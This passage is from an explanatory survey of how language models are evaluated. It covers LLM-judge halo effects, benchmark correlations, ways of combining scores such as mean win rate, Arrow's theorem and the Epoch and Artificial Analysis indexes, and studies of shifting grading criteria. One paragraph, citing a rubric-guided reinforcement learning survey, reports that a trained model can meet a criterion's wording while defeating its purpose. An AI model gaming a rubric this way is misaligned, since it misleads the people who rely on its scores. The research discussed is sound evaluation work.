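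Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured this effect on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Four judges compared each model's response with one from a reference model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Although the prompt included an instruction not to mix criteria, the average rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

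A high correlation doesn't prove that the judges blurred the criteria. The models in that comparison ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and even a perfect judge would find GPT-4 both more correct and more complete. The criteria also overlapped in the rubric itself. Correctness included following instructions on style, and judges were told that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness.

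Feuer and colleagues then tested whether the five grades could explain the overall verdict. They fitted a formula that predicts the verdict from the grades and measured how much of the variation it missed:

| Judge | Variation in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

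The team concludes that judges often don't follow their own rubric, but two details of the setup may make the figures look worse than they are. The prompt asked judges to decide for each request how much each criterion should count, which a formula with fixed weights can't capture. The software also failed to extract grades from 13% to 17% of the judgments DeepSeek made without reasoning, and recorded them as ties. This almost never happened with GPT-4o-mini, so its 26.2% is easier to trust.

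The team also had judges grade correctness, conciseness and style separately. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. That could mean the judges still relied on a general impression, or that the better models really were better on all three. The study covers one benchmark and four judges that are now old.

To separate these explanations, researchers have to account for how good each text really is. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did this with 12 judges and 2,377 student essays. It measured the halo effect by how far a judge's marks for different qualities still moved together after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness.

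Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the judges' halo was at least as large as that of trained human raters. A closer comparison, in which people and judges marked the same kind of essay on the same scale, found no credible evidence that the judges' halo was larger. Human marks are therefore not a halo-free standard. Asking judges to grade each quality in a separate request roughly halved their halo. Separate requests cost more, but they are a sensible default when the individual grades matter.

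### Correlation and the choice between two models

Evaluators who rank hundreds of models can reasonably save money by dropping any criterion that correlates highly with another, but doing so is a mistake when someone has to choose between two models.

Suppose test A ranks ten models from 1 to 10, and test B swaps every pair of neighbors, so that its order is 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10, 9. Each model moves by one place. Spearman's correlation is

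1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 10 / 990 = 0.94

where d is how many places a model moves and n is the number of models. The two tests look nearly interchangeable, yet they disagree about which model is best, and about every other pair of neighbors. Buyers usually choose between neighbors, because they have already ruled out the weak models.

The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. BBH and MMLU-Pro have a correlation of 0.96 across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but 0.88 among those with at least 30 billion parameters. The change is far greater for MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Their correlation is about 0.5 across the whole leaderboard, where the top model overall ranked 441st on MATH, but −0.64 in a selection of 188 well-known models. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix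 of model sizes. A large model can be expected to beat a small one on both tests, but when two models are mid-sized, the one that does better on MATH may well do worse on MuSR.

Rankings also leave out how large the differences are. Typos lowered TNLG v2's accuracy by 34 points on one HELM test. If they lowered every model's accuracy by exactly that much, accuracy and robustness would correlate perfectly, even if none of the models were good enough to use.

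A correlation between scores describes existing models, and a change in training can weaken it. In the HELM data that Burnell and colleagues analyzed, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting ordinary text. The shop should therefore test both candidate models on every quality its customers would notice, even if one of those qualities added no information to a leaderboard.

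## How several scores become one ranking

A company that tests two models on six qualities will rarely find one of them ahead on all six. To choose between them, it has to decide how much a loss on one quality matters compared with a gain on another. A leaderboard's designers make that decision for all their readers. Combining the scores into a single number also makes progress easy to follow. Epoch AI used its index to report that GPT-4 held first place for about a year after March 2023, and that no later leader had lasted much longer than three months.

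Most rankings come from a plain mean, a weighted mean or a mean win rate. An evaluator can also skip the ranking and discard only the models that another model beats on every criterion.

### Means and weights

A plain mean is easy to understand, and a model's mean doesn't change when other models join the leaderboard. But a mean only makes sense if the scores are comparable. Liang and colleagues decided against using one for HELM Lite because averaging different metrics is "dubious semantically". A score of 0.30 is poor on a multiple-choice exam but can be respectable on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

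Criteria with equal weights can also have very unequal effects on the ranking. If models range from 0.40 to 0.90 on accuracy but only from 0.80 to 0.84 on clarity, accuracy will determine nearly the whole ranking. A common remedy is the z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a model's score is from the average. This can fail badly when one model is an outlier. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) showed this on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Average z-scores ranked a program that always gives the most common answer above BERT and T5, two strong models of the time. The program's accuracy score was about half of theirs, but it was very fast and typos never changed its answer.

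A weighted mean makes the importance of each criterion explicit. Suppose model X scores 0.90 on accuracy and 0.40 on honest abstention, while model Y scores 0.80 and 0.90. If accuracy has weight w and abstention has the rest, X leads when

0.90w + 0.40(1 − w) > 0.80w + 0.90(1 − w)

This simplifies to 0.10w > 0.50(1 − w), so X leads only if accuracy has more than five sixths of the weight.

| Weight on accuracy | Model X | Model Y |
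|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 0.775 | 0.825 |
| 83.3% | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Anyone who ranks X first therefore thinks that a point of accuracy is worth more than five points of abstention. That may be reasonable for a trivia game, but probably not for a pharmacy. More careful testing of X and Y can't settle which weighting is right, because that depends on how much errors harm the people who use the model.

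Any mean also lets a strength make up for a weakness. A model that scores 1.00 on accuracy and 0 on safety gets the same mean as one that scores 0.50 on both. Evaluators who object to this can set a minimum for a criterion, as FrontierCode does with its blockers.

### Mean win rate

HELM Lite ranks models by mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats in each scenario, averaged across scenarios. This avoids the problem of combining scores in different units, but the result depends on which models are in the comparison, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

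Suppose model A beats model B on the first two of three scenarios. A's mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. Two more models, C and D, then join the comparison. Both lose to A and B on the first two scenarios but fall between them on the third.

| | Two models, best first | Four models, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Scenario 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Scenario 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |
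| A's mean win rate | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.67 |
| B's mean win rate | (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33 | (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 3 = 0.78 |

B now leads, though none of A's or B's scores have changed. B gains more from the newcomers because it beats them on every scenario, while A beats them on only two. If C had joined alone, A and B would have tied at 0.67. B's developer could cause this reversal by entering two of its own weaker models.

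In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals in HELM's MMLU results. They ranked 15 models on high-school world history by averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as mean win rate. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Adding one model caused such reversals in 44 of the 57 MMLU subjects.

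Besides handling different units, mean win rate is harder to rig than a plain mean. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of MMLU's 57 subjects a developer would have to include in a model's training to rank it first. They assumed that training on a subject makes the model the best at it. The median was 44.5 subjects under mean win rate, but only 16 under a plain mean. This is probably because a near-perfect score on a hard subject raises a plain mean a lot, while first place counts the same under mean win rate whatever the margin.

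### Arrow's theorem

The reversal between A and B is an example of a general problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating tests as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tests and three models, no rule that uses only the order of the models on each test can always produce a consistent ranking and meet all of these conditions:

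- **Universality:** the rule works for every possible combination of orders.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if every test puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single test always determines the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two, whatever other models are present.

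Mean win rate breaks the independence condition. A simple majority vote on each pair of models satisfies it, but may not produce a ranking at all. Gordienko and Jansen's team give a case from MMLU's formal logic questions, with three criteria as the voters:

| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

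GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two criteria out of three, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Each model loses to another, so none ranks first.

The team searched through combinations of models and criteria and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Most combinations had no cycles, and majority voting produced a consistent ranking in 94% of nearly 200,000 combinations. However, many of those combinations contained several slightly different versions of exact match, which naturally agree. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the figure was 81%. Arrow's theorem rules out a guarantee of consistency for every possible set of results, but a particular benchmark may have no cycles, and its designers can check for them.

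The theorem doesn't cover means, because they use the size of each score as well as the order. C and D don't affect A's or B's mean. But to use means, the evaluator has to assume that a gain of 0.1 on one test is comparable to a gain of 0.1 on another, and Zhang and Hardt point out that any such common scale is arbitrary.

### Diverse benchmarks are less stable

Zhang and Hardt also measured how fragile real rankings are. They studied seven benchmarks that use means and eleven that use win rates, including some for image models. For each benchmark, they calculated diversity, which is how much its tests disagree about the order of the models, and how much changes that should be irrelevant could alter the ranking.

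Zhang and Hardt tested how adding models affects rankings based on win rates. They ranked the top fifth of the models alone, then searched the rest for the group whose addition would change that ranking most. In over half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move by half the length of the ranking or more.

For rankings based on mean scores, they replaced some of a test's correct answers with random ones. This has the same effect as lowering the test's weight, because it shrinks the gaps between models on that test by the same proportion without changing their order. On an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, weights that differed by at most a factor of two could move one of the top 100 models by about 45 places.

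More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs that changed order was 0.96 for means and 0.61 for win rates. The order changes are worst cases, since an algorithm looked for the most disruptive change each time. Ordinary additions or changes of weight would usually reorder fewer pairs. The pattern makes sense, because if all the tests agree, any weights give the same ranking. Criteria that measure separate things are worth having, but they make the ranking depend more on how someone combines them.

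### Keeping every model that isn't beaten

Evaluators can avoid weights by discarding only the models that another model beats on every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) published scores and costs in July that show how this works:

| Model | Score on the overall index | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 54 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | $0.26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 |

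The rule removes GLM-5.2 because Grok 4.5 scores higher and costs less. It keeps Muse Spark 1.1 only because that model ties with GPT-5.6 Luna on the score. A common stricter version also removes a model if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, which leaves Grok 4.5 and Luna. The buyer still has to decide whether three more points are worth an extra ten cents.

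The rule removes fewer models as the number of criteria grows. If two models are equally likely to win on each of seven unrelated criteria, the chance that one of them wins on all seven is 1 in 64. The rule can also keep useless models. The program that always gives the most common answer had perfect robustness and fairness scores on Dynaboard, so no model could beat it on every criterion. Requiring a minimum accuracy would remove it.

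When majority voting produces a cycle and no model beats all the others, Gordienko and Jansen's team recommend a different shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside the group. The user can then choose from the group by whatever matters most, such as accuracy. In the formal logic example, however, the shortlist would contain all three models.

### Letting users set the weights

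If the right weights depend on the user, a leaderboard can let each user choose them. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) proposed this before HELM existed. It borrowed the concept of utility from economics, where it means the benefit someone gets from a product. A programmer of multiplayer games may prefer a fast model with 90% accuracy to a slow one with 95%, while a researcher who needs a record score to get a paper accepted may prefer the slow one, so no single ranking can suit both.

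Leaderboards of the time mostly ranked models by accuracy and did not penalize size, delay or energy use. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that this discouraged useful work. If simple models score 78% and 81% and the leader scores 92%, a small model that scores 85% could be what many people need, but its developer gets little recognition for it. They wanted leaderboards to require developers to report size, delay and energy use. They also wanted users to be able to set their own weights and filter out unsuitable models, and suggested separate leaderboards for different types of user.

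Ma and colleagues, who included Ethayarajh, built a leaderboard of this kind. Dynaboard measured accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and converted them all into points of accuracy. To find the exchange rate for memory, for example, the team sorted the models by accuracy, calculated how much memory use changed per point of accuracy between each model and the next, and averaged the results. If the rate is half a gigabyte per point, saving one gigabyte is worth two points. The overall score is then

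Dynascore = Σ weight × (metric / exchange rate)

By default, accuracy has half the weight and the other qualities share the rest equally. Users can change the weights to produce a different ranking. On a test of classifying texts as positive or negative, T5 ranked third by default and FastText, a much simpler program, ranked last. When the team shifted weight to speed and memory, FastText rose to third, although its accuracy score was 53 and T5's was 73.

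The default exchange rates have a weak basis because they reflect the models that developers happened to build, not what users would give up. If one model is both more accurate and smaller than the next, there is no trade-off between them, but the method still treats the difference as one. The rates also change as models are added, so the default ranking can shift for much the same reason as a mean win rate.

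User-set weights help only people who know what weights they want. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggested asking users how much they would pay to cut a model's delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds, or inferring their preferences from the models they use. Researchers can also estimate weights by regression from people's overall ratings.

### What the leading indexes do in 2026

HELM's later leaderboards use mean scores, and the best-known index of current models, from Artificial Analysis, uses a weighted mean. Version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted 25%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

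Avoiding hallucination on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 5% in the index, and accuracy has a weight of 10%. A model that cut its hallucination rate by 55 points, from GPT-6.2 Astra's level to Gemini 4 Argon's, would gain 2.75 points on the index. It would gain the same amount by raising its accuracy on those questions by 27.5 points. None of the nine evaluations tests social bias or toxicity, so neither has any weight in the index.

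The weights also change between versions. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted them toward tasks for agents, so the same model can score differently in different versions. One of the index's tests, AA-Briefcase, rates models partly by comparing their work in pairs, so adding new models can change the ratings of earlier ones, as happens with mean win rate. To keep this from affecting scores within a version, the index uses the rating each model had when it was added.

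A model's total score can hide large differences between its abilities. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4 with 26.0 overall, but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. Artificial Analysis publishes the separate results, and also offers indexes for single professions, which are close to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's leaderboards for types of user. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* explains that these indexes weight each ability by how often it comes up in the work. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% of the weight to long tasks with tools and 25% to business knowledge. Frequency is a sensible starting point, but it can give too little weight to rare mistakes that do a lot of harm, such as an error in a tax return.

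Epoch AI avoids setting weights by hand. Its index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, with a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from the published results, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

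The value judgment remains, because someone still chooses the benchmarks, and each one's influence depends on how well it separates models along a single scale of capability, which may have little to do with what a user needs. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low score even if it is very good in its field. An advantage of the method is that every score comes with a range of uncertainty. Epoch AI's data put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, with 90% intervals of about 158 to 170 and 158 to 169, so the data don't show which is more capable.

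## The argument that criteria cannot be fixed before outputs are seen

Every way of combining scores starts with a list of criteria chosen in advance. After watching developers grade a model's work, Shankar and colleagues called it "impossible" to settle every criterion before people have judged some outputs. If they are right, even a long and careful list will have gaps, some of which evaluators will find only by reading what the model writes.

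### The argument step by step

The argument rests on three claims:

1. What counts as a good output depends on its use.
2. People cannot state all their criteria until they have seen outputs.
3. Outputs change when someone changes the model or the prompt.

It follows that a list fixed beforehand will be incomplete and will go out of date.

The online shop fits this pattern. Its descriptions should end by inviting the reader to buy, which would be a fault in a consumer magazine. Its editor noticed the false promises only after reading forty descriptions. If the shop moves to a newer model, the false promises may stop and a new fault may appear, such as opening every description with the same question.

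The argument depends mostly on the claim that people need to see outputs before they can settle their criteria. If a shop could foresee every fault, it could write one list on the first day and use it for any model. This would be true even if every shop needed different criteria.

### Nine practitioners and 100 tweets

The main evidence is a user study of EvalGen, a tool that Shankar and colleagues built to help developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that agrees best with those marks.

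The researchers' prompt told GPT-3.5-Turbo to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, describe each name in one sentence and leave out hashtags. All nine participants had experience building products with language models. They had up to 40 minutes to put together a set of checks while thinking aloud.

The five participants who wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had a criterion that the extracted names should be proper nouns. At first they marked an output as bad if even one name wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

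Two participants interpreted a seemingly clear rule about hashtags differently when a tweet contained "#Nike". One didn't want Nike in the output at all, while the other wanted the company's name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check for the # character, which matched only the second participant's grades. A third participant began to rethink the rule after noticing that the model sometimes kept the symbol and sometimes dropped it, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

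Asked whether the final checks matched their grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Those who gave low ratings did so mainly because they were still unsure of their own criteria.

These are good examples of criteria drift, but the study is a weak basis for the word "impossible". The participants were volunteers who answered a Twitter post about the problem of checking automatic evaluators, so they may have been unusually alert to it. They hadn't written the prompt, and most used it unchanged, so some of the drift may have come from learning an unfamiliar task. A developer who had run the same system for a year might already have settled the hashtag question.

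Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped participants settle their criteria. Participants changed their criteria in response to the outputs, so they could keep changing them whenever they saw new outputs, much as courts keep refining a legal standard as new cases arise. The study's 40-minute sessions were too short to test this prediction.

The study also contains evidence that a useful, though incomplete, list of criteria can be written before outputs are seen. GPT-4 suggested criteria from the prompt alone, and eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well these matched what they wanted. They typically deleted some and added one or two of their own.

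### The comparison with SPADE

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, a tool that selects criteria and writes checks without human input. They used the 100 product descriptions and a second set of 84 outputs in which GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted details such as symptoms from doctor–patient calls. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that the checks wrongly reject.

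| | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| False failure rate | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Of the 49 bad product descriptions, EvalGen caught about 36 with four checks, while SPADE caught about 24 with nine. Both also rejected about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. On the medical outputs, EvalGen needed fewer checks than SPADE but caught no more of the bad outputs, and both tools missed two thirds of them.

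The comparison supports having a person choose the criteria, but it doesn't test whether that person has to see outputs first. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria, and two of them had also graded the outputs. Criteria such as a word limit and a ban on links are easy to state without reading any outputs.

Some of the improvement may also have come from a better way of checking the same criterion. To detect negative reviews, SPADE generated code that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". EvalGen used an LLM judge to check that the description stayed positive throughout, which can catch complaints phrased differently.

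### What people can say before they read anything

A more direct test is to ask people for their criteria before and after they see outputs. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, did this with five dietitians, five math teachers and ten lay users who had consulted a dietitian or received help with their studies. Each person read a prompt, such as a request for dietary advice from a woman with Crohn's disease, and spent about 10 minutes writing criteria. They then read three models' answers and spent about 15 minutes revising the list or adding to it. Each person did this for three prompts, and five language models went through the same two stages.

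The experts had plenty to say in advance. Dietitians set exact limits for the sugar, fiber and protein in a breakfast cereal, and teachers named the algebra steps that a hint should mention. But experts and lay users alike wrote about as many criteria after reading the answers as before. What they wrote about changed, as these averages per person from the nutrition tasks show:

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians, before | Dietitians, after | Lay users, before | Lay users, after |
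|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Being easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Visual layout | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The dietitians wrote no criteria about layout or ease of understanding until they saw answers, and then wrote more than five each. This supports the claim that people can't list all their criteria in advance. But the lay users had thought of layout before they saw any answers. A list the two groups wrote together beforehand would have had fewer gaps than either group's own. A gap in one person's list is therefore weak evidence that nobody could have filled it beforehand.

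The design may also exaggerate the effect of seeing outputs. In the second stage, the researchers told everyone to refine their criteria or add more. No group spent those 15 minutes reconsidering its criteria without seeing outputs, so some of the additions may have come from the extra time.

People who had the same use in mind also disagreed about what counts as good. One language model's criterion required an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar. A dietitian who had read the same answers wanted the term left out. Criteria therefore depend on more than the use, since the shop's editor and its customers may disagree about the same description.

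### Standards that follow the outputs

After reading the answers, the experts, lay users and language models began to write similar criteria, often about features the answers already had. After one answer began by explaining that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that an answer should state this right away. Another dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods after seeing clearly laid-out answers.

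Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or a kind of overfitting, in which people match their criteria so closely to a few examples that the criteria work badly on others. For example, a grader who has read three answers with bullet points may start to treat bullet points as part of quality and mark down a good answer written in paragraphs. The risk seems greater for language models, because they mostly described the outputs they were shown, while people also wrote criteria about errors and missing information.

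The change to the proper-noun rule raises the same doubt. The participants may have realized that one ordinary noun did no harm. Or they may have lowered their standard to what GPT-3.5-Turbo could manage, in which case they would be too lenient with a better model.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend collecting experts' criteria before they see any outputs, then bringing the experts back later to look for errors and omissions. This is sensible because the team keeps a record of the original standard and can see what changed and ask why. But the researchers haven't tested the procedure in practice or checked whether criteria from either stage lead to more reliable grades.

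Grades can also change without any change in criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 scientists rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Agreement between the two ratings was 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. One person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the change wasn't noise.

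The scientists also rated each idea on eight fixed qualities, including originality and clarity. The weight they gave each quality did not change significantly between the two rounds. They could not add a ninth quality, so the study doesn't rule out the kind of drift that Shankar's team saw, but its results are a good reason not to infer new criteria from new grades alone. The evidence from EvalGen is stronger here because participants explained what they wanted to change. Steady grades can also be misleading, as when one EvalGen participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

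### Whether a list settles

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people eventually stop changing their criteria. The researchers first asked 12 people who had experience with LLM judges to instruct a model to score essays, résumés, patient notes or product listings. Participants discovered their criteria gradually as they worked, and one wondered whether the list would ever be complete.

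The team then built Attune, a tool that derives a first list of criteria from the items themselves and lets the user edit it. Eight specialists, including an emergency surgeon and a real estate attorney, each used it for 35 to 40 minutes. This time, participants rarely went back to the list after a first check, in which five added one or two criteria and five deleted one to three. The surgeon, for example, added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children.

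Participants spent most of the remaining time on how to combine the criteria into a score. The surgeon wanted the rules to depend on the case, because altered consciousness matters more in an alcohol overdose than in an injury. A teaching assistant preferred to add two points to an essay for reflecting on personal experience and subtract one for each grammatical error. A list of criteria can therefore be stable while people are still deciding how much each one counts.

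The list may have settled because it was already based on the items, which would fit the argument that criteria have to come from examples. But people may also accept a plausible list too readily when a tool gives them one. Some participants added a criterion, saw that it applied to none of the items, and took this as a sign that Attune's list was complete. This is weak evidence, because Attune can find only qualities that the items display. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete and warn that presenting criteria and rules so neatly risks "a false sense of objectivity".

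They also had four language models derive criteria from the same items. The overlap between the models' lists was 0.84 for patient notes and 0.53 for essays, where 1 means identical lists. Criteria for more subjective tasks may therefore depend more on which person or model draws up the list.

Most of the items in these studies were not language model outputs, so the need to read them before settling on criteria isn't specific to AI. Teachers do the same when they revise a grading rubric after seeing the common mistakes in the first few papers.

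### Discovering a criterion or forming one

Someone who adds a criterion while grading may have held it all along. The shop's editor would have agreed on her first day that a description shouldn't promise every buyer what one customer reported, but nobody had asked her. Dietitians had named diets to avoid before they read any answers. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added both to the list. These were new examples of an existing objection to unsuitable diets.

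In other cases, a person has no view until they have to judge an output. Many people have never considered whether "#Nike" counts as a mention of Nike. A grader who hesitates over it may be making up a standard on the spot rather than trying to remember one.

This difference affects whether a grade can be wrong. If the editor always objected to false promises, she made a mistake by her own standard when she gave high marks to descriptions that contained them. She should correct those marks, and it makes sense to ask how often an LLM judge agrees with the corrected ones.

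Suppose instead that a grader first forms a view about hashtags while grading the thirtieth tweet. The earlier grades weren't mistakes, because the grader had no standard that covered the case. Regrading those tweets makes the set consistent, but it doesn't recover an existing correct answer. If an LLM judge then agrees with the grader 90% of the time, that figure applies to one version of the criteria and may change when the grader revises them. Shankar and colleagues raise this problem when they ask whether there is a "ground truth" set of labels to collect at all.

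Grades based on a newly formed criterion can still be wrong, because the grader may apply the criterion carelessly or the criterion may not suit the purpose. If the names from the tweets go into a database of people and companies, ordinary nouns will clutter it even if the graders have come to accept them. The shop can check its criteria against returns and complaints. These checks limit what graders can reasonably decide, but they won't settle every case.

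An experiment could help distinguish criteria people already held from criteria they formed while grading. Researchers could give two randomly chosen groups different outputs for the same task, then show each group the criteria the other had added. If people accepted the other group's additions as obvious, they probably already held those criteria. If they defended only the criteria that fitted their own examples, they probably formed them while grading. Szymanski and colleagues showed everyone the same three answers to each prompt, so their results can't answer this question.

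### How a list goes out of date

The evidence that lists of criteria become outdated is less direct, because none of these teams repeated its study with a newer model. Some outdated criteria are harmless. If the shop's next model never repeats a customer's complaint, every description will pass the check for complaints. The check will no longer help to compare descriptions, but its results will still be correct.

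A more serious problem arises if a criterion keeps the same wording but comes to reward something else. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) discusses how a model trained with a rubric can learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion while defeating its purpose. For example, a model that earns points for inviting the reader to buy might do so in every sentence. The survey proposes measuring this shift as 1 minus the correlation between a criterion's scores at the start of training and its scores later on. Nobody has yet validated this measure in practice.

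Users' standards can also change while the model stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions hadn't changed. The votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one, call a tie or vote that both are bad.

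For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. That figure includes all causes, but the share still rose after the researchers accounted for measured changes in the prompts and the website. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Better models had probably raised people's expectations. If so, a pass mark that suited users in 2023 would have been too lenient a year later, even for a company that had never changed its model. Voters didn't give reasons, so the data can't show whether they had new criteria or applied their old ones more strictly.

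### From one application to general models

Most of the evidence for the argument comes from people judging one task with a known purpose. The designers of a general benchmark don't know who will use the models or for what, so their lists are likely to have even more gaps. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can consider every scenario or every quality, and that the importance of a quality depends on the scenario. Speed, for instance, may matter more on a phone. They also write that people can't conceive of the full range of tasks until they see technology that makes them think of new ones, which is close to the point Shankar's team makes.

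"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) nevertheless defends listing scenarios and qualities from the top down, because this makes omissions visible. A list drawn only from outputs doesn't show what it leaves out. If none of the forty descriptions reveals a customer's name, the shop's editor may never think of privacy, although one leak could do more damage than forty clumsy sentences. HELM's core scores also omit privacy, but its longer list of qualities includes it, so readers can see that it wasn't scored.

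HELM also has a different purpose from EvalGen. Liang and colleagues want to evaluate the model itself rather than a system built for one use, so HELM tests every model under the same conditions. A developer improving one product can change the criteria every week, but someone comparing 30 models would have to grade all of them again after each change.

Rising expectations may affect rankings less than pass marks. In the Chatbot Arena data for 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs rose by 1.91 points a month, but among the votes that chose a winner, the stronger model's share stayed at about 66.5%, with no trend. People can therefore become harder to please without changing their minds about which model is better. Chen and colleagues measured overall preferences, though, so the result doesn't show that a fixed list of criteria would also keep producing the right ranking.

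The argument is weak for questions with settled answers. A grader can know that the cafeteria has 9 apples without reading a model's outputs. But it can be hard to tell in advance which tasks have settled answers, and extracting names from tweets seemed to be such a task until hashtags came up. One EvalGen participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Designers of a general benchmark could do the same with outputs from several models, then fix the criteria before grading.

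## Deriving criteria from users' comments, ratings and choices

A company that wants to base its criteria on real outputs may already have useful evidence in its users' comments, ratings and choices between alternative answers. Users usually explain in a comment what was wrong, while a rating or a choice records only their verdict. Researchers have built tools that turn each of these kinds of evidence into a list of criteria. Most of these tools have a language model propose criteria, then check them against what people wrote, rated or chose.

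### From comments to criteria

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) starts with comments on AI agents. In less than five minutes, someone looks at a run, the full record of an agent's work on one task, and writes down what was good or bad about it. One user praised an agent's consistent vacation plan but complained that the agent froze in the last few minutes.

GPT-4o splits each comment into aspects. An aspect consists of something the agent did, what the person said about it, and whether that was praise or criticism. The vacation comment has two aspects, praise for the itinerary and criticism of the freeze.

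Another model, o3-mini, groups similar aspects from all the comments into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behavior. It puts praise and criticism of the same quality in the same metric, so it can group the complaint about the freeze with another user's remark that the agent wrote and ran a script quickly. The team also tried ordinary clustering software, but it mostly grouped the remarks by task instead of by behavior.

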